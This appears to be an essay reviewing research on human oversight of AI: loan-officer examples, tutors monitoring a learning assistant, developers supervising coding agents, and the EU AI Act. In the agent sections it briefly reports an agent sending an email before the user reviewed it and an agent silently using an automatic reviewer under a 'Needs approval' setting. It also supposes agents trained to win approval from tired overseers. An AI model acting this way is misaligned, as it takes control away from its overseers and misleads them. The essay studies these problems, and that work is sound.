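Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that signing off on decisions and monitoring a system differ in kind. They call a human in the loop a "gate", which every decision must pass, and a human on the loop a "switch", which can redirect a process that runs without her. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which the change from gate to switch is just one more step up, from a computer that acts only with a person's approval to one that gives the person limited time to veto.

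Baum and Laux reserve the term "human oversight" for oversight by a human on the loop who is prepared and equipped to monitor the system consciously and step in when necessary, so as to reduce risks substantially. A loan officer who has to click "approve" for every loan is part of the process, and clicking alone does not count as overseeing the system. If she approves out of routine, she provides no oversight.

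Baum and Laux are right about routine approval, but the problem doesn't seem to be that decisions need approval before they take effect. A loan officer who must sign every loan might read each file carefully and refuse the bad ones, while a colleague assigned to monitor automatic decisions ignores the screen. Only the officer who signs protects the bank. Baum and Laux can easily explain the colleague's case, since they say that being on the loop is necessary for oversight but not sufficient. The careful officer is harder for them to explain, because by their definition an overseer is not a necessary link in the process she oversees, and no loan goes out without this officer's signature.

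They answer that one person can be both an overseer and a component, depending on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The software produces recommendations without her, so she can oversee that process and correct its results. Lending cannot go ahead without her, so she is a component of the lending process. This view is consistent, but it means that a single click can both contribute to lending and correct the software's results. Whether the click amounts to oversight then depends on what she knows and how carefully she checks the recommendation.

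The distinction is still useful. An officer whose job is to keep loans moving has a reason to approve them, and Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions. The distinction also helps explain why felt and actual control might differ. In the flight simulator, pressing a button to engage the system's choice was enough to raise participants' ratings. An officer who signs every loan without reading it might likewise feel more in control than a monitor who stops the few loans that need stopping.

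### Four conditions, and where felt control enters

What does a person in either position need in order to reduce risks? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions:

- causal power: she can change the system or its effects, for example with a stop button that works
- epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it
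- self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks

According to the paper, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. Each of these four conditions is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The conditions come from conceptual analysis, and the paper does not test them on overseers at work.

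Feeling in control is not one of the four conditions, but it could affect three of them. Sterz and colleagues expect motivation to help people stay informed, keep their self-control and maintain the right intentions, and they count autonomy among the job characteristics that motivate people. An officer who believes that her checks matter may examine the next file more carefully. But that belief cannot give her causal power, such as a working stop button.

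Feeling in control can hide a lack of actual control. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as stop buttons that malfunction or workplaces that ignore an overseer's actions by default. An officer who doesn't know that her stop button is broken has no reason to ask for a repair. People can also feel less control than they have, as some of the child-welfare screeners did.

Wanting to feel in control may do harm. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system's outputs to feel needed. An employer who judged oversight by the number of overrides would mistake this behavior for diligence.

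### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

In the field study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) examined how eight university tutors experienced monitoring an AI learning assistant over several months. The 159 students on their statistics course used the assistant for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The students had already received its answers by then, so the tutors could affect only later conversations. Baum and Laux call this asynchronous oversight.

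Over the three months, the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students. Eight tutors each reviewing five conversations a week would cover about 480 in twelve weeks, or roughly a fifth of the total if each interaction was one conversation.

The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors rated their autonomy highly and found the workload manageable. They could choose what to look for, and they developed their own guidelines. But they found the reading repetitive and doubted that their feedback mattered. One said they "don't know whether it helps". Seven of them raised this doubt in the first workshop and all eight in the second.

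Their doubts were justified, because the feedback changed the assistant only once, in the ninth week. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the feedback first. The researchers then turned recurring complaints into new instructions for the assistant, mainly to keep explanations of context short and to give away less in hints. They also added features to the tutors' screens, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing conversations with other tutors, and a way to message students.

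Tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. Ratings of mastery, which covered clear goals and feedback on performance, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But the uncertainty about impact remained, and one tutor even used the messages meant for students to comment on the assistant's errors. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen cannot make up for the problem when what overseers do doesn't affect how the system then behaves.

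### Freedom over the work, influence over the system

The tutors' high autonomy ratings are consistent with their doubts about impact. The three statements about autonomy covered whether the task let them decide the order of their work, make many decisions on their own, and work with independence and freedom. A tutor could agree with all three even if the teaching team deleted her feedback without reading it.

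The tutors had high perceived autonomy but low perceived control. Autonomy here means freedom over how to work, such as choosing which conversation to open, what to criticise in it, and when to do so. Control means influence over what happens as a result, such as whether the assistant answers the next student differently.

Perceived control and autonomy usually go together for someone who decides each case. A loan officer who is free to refuse an application determines what happens to it. Someone who monitors a system can have one without the other, especially when they review its actions afterward. A study of people who monitor should therefore ask about both, for example by adding the statement "What I do changes how the system behaves."

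More influence would not have solved all of the tutors' problems. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another. The tutors had no shared standard for how the assistant should behave, so it is hard to say which of their interventions were corrections. Actual control requires recognising errors, which is possible only after someone has decided what counts as an error.

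Eight tutors are too few to draw statistical conclusions from the ratings, and they used the new features for only about three weeks. They also taught students directly, which may have made it easier to accept having little influence over the assistant. People who only monitor might mind this lack of influence more.

Faas and colleagues' 2025 workshops on overseeing AI grading show how people use their freedom when there is too much to check. Experts in computer science or psychology had 20 minutes to check the AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating.

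Participants felt better about more selective approaches. Some worked out the AI system's strengths and weaknesses to find undeserved points, while others focused on borderline grades or on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. These approaches may all make an overseer feel freer, but they are not equally useful. Checking borderline tests helps because a small error can change the result, but tests that are enjoyable to grade are no more likely than others to contain errors.

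### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents plan and carry out several steps by themselves, such as editing files or sending emails. Their users often have to oversee them while doing their own work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls one level of autonomy "user as an approver". At this level, the agent works alone and turns to the user only when something blocks it. The user monitors most of the work but must approve certain actions before the agent takes them. The paper leaves open how to keep users from approving actions without properly considering them.

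In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
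| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a concern. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which people regret that the agent acted even if it did the job well. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may be due to the quality of the message.

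Pochampally and colleagues had considered the submission check the highest-stakes task, but students were content to let the agent proceed. The researchers therefore suspect that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways at once. In the submission check, the agent only identified the right file and left the final step to the student.

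These ratings concern trust and approval, so they are only indirect evidence of how much control people feel they have. They suggest that people may want to approve some actions beforehand and only monitor the rest. But a student who wants to approve emails at first may start approving them without reading them after she has seen many.

More experienced users rely less on watching agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits for agents in advance, planned tasks with them and reviewed the results, but rarely monitored them in real time. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked. One had to stop an agent, rewrite the instructions and start again because it did not get back on track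 when redirected.

Reviewing the results was also difficult because the developers had not written the code themselves. Some took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent's plan accurately described what it had done, or that code was correct if it passed the tests. Others were stricter, and one approved every line.

Many developers divided the work into small tasks whose results they could check, which restores some of the conditions of deciding case by case. Baum and Laux would call the limits developers set in advance "anticipatory oversight", and they expect it to remain workable when agents act too quickly for anyone to watch. A developer who relies on such limits might have considerable influence without feeling in control at any particular moment.

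In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, users of Anthropic's Claude Code interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on the style of coding, but pushed back after about 46 per cent of their prompts. People seem to correct finished work far more often than they stop work in progress. Even users who let the agent write all the code pushed back often, so they were not simply passive.

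However, these rates do not measure actual control. Users may interrupt rarely because little goes wrong, because they aren't watching, or because most turns are too short to interrupt. Some of the pushback may also have been mistaken. To find out, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors and which of those errors users noticed.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 per cent of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. How much autonomy agents had varied much more between developers than between activities. The paper also hypothesises that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read its approval requests less closely. If so, feeling able to step in later would make people less careful when deciding whether to approve an action.

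Users may also be wrong about whether an agent needs their approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Under a setting labelled "Needs approval", Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer without telling the user, and in one case the reviewer approved the creation of an email draft. A draft is easy to delete, but a user who believed the label would have thought that the agent could do nothing without her approval. With 5 of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users cannot easily intervene until the agent has finished.

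### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, which is that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. They think agents make this worse because agents produce more plans, actions and text than a person can follow. Users who receive one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve and get less practice at the work they have to judge.

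If developers treat quick approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, the agents may become good at getting approval from tired people. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not claim to have observed it.

Their position paper presents no new data. It relies on research about older forms of automation, recent studies of AI use and developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay engaged. Some of this evidence fits the claim well, such as reports from developers who found agent-written code hard to understand. Reports from radiation planners who said they had become slower at planning by hand fit it even better. But Passi co-wrote both studies, so they are not independent support.

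Other evidence fits less well. In one study the paper cites, people showed weaker brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model, but this doesn't establish that they had lost an ability afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also list "cognitive surrender" among the patterns of decline, but it comes from Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, which show that people checked poorly within a single session, not that they lost skill over time.

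Much of the evidence concerns people who handed over a task they used to do themselves, so their loss of skill may come from lack of practice rather than from overseeing. A loan officer who monitored the system in the mornings and decided applications herself in the afternoons might keep her skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice of this kind, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors to test whether overseers still notice mistakes. They also warn that employers could misuse these tests to judge staff performance.

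One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Developers who split work into small tasks have already adapted to some extent.

People may not notice that their judgement has become less independent. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an AI warning system for so long that her sense of danger has come to match its warnings. She can still override an alert, but even her disagreement draws on what she has learned from the system. She might feel fully in control even though she has become a weaker check on the system.

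### What the AI Act asks, and who takes the blame

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Sterz and colleagues explain, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and providers have to identify suitable measures. Mitchell and colleagues list what the Act expects overseers to be able to do:

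- watch for anomalies and interpret the system's outputs
- stay alert to automation bias and overreliance
- intervene, and disregard, override or reverse an output

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

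Nothing on the list concerns how much control an overseer feels. Whether a bank's officers rate their control at 2 or 6 out of 7, the rating would not prove a breach or compliance. Ratings could still help inspectors decide what to check. If officers say they have no influence, somebody should check whether the stop button works and whether anyone acts on their reports. In their study of the tutors, Faas and colleagues cite a proposal that tests of compliance should also consider what overseers' jobs are like, which would give felt control an indirect role.

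Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than nominal human approval. Baum and Laux contrast it with Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, that wording excludes any decision in which a person took part, so a loan officer who approved every application without reading it might satisfy the rule. A person who can monitor the system and stop it may offer better protection, although she takes part in few decisions.

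If the protection fails, the person monitoring the AI system may take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The blame falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

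Suppose the loan officer was on duty when the system unlawfully refused an applicant. The system made 2,000 decisions that day, and she had time to examine 40, which did not include this one. The log records only that she was at her desk and did not press the button, and it would look the same for an officer who had stopped paying attention. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she is not responsible if she could not have known about the refusal, but her manager may still hold her responsible.

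Feeling in control could make things worse for a person monitoring an AI system, because she might accept responsibility for something she could not have prevented, like the drone participants who had several options. Feeling powerless would not protect her either, since the German loan consultants still had to answer to customers when the system refused a loan.

If an employee oversees AI recommendations at a bank, the bank could treat her more fairly by recording which cases she opened, what the screen showed and how long she had to act. Investigators could then tell whether she missed an error on the screen or never had a chance to see it.
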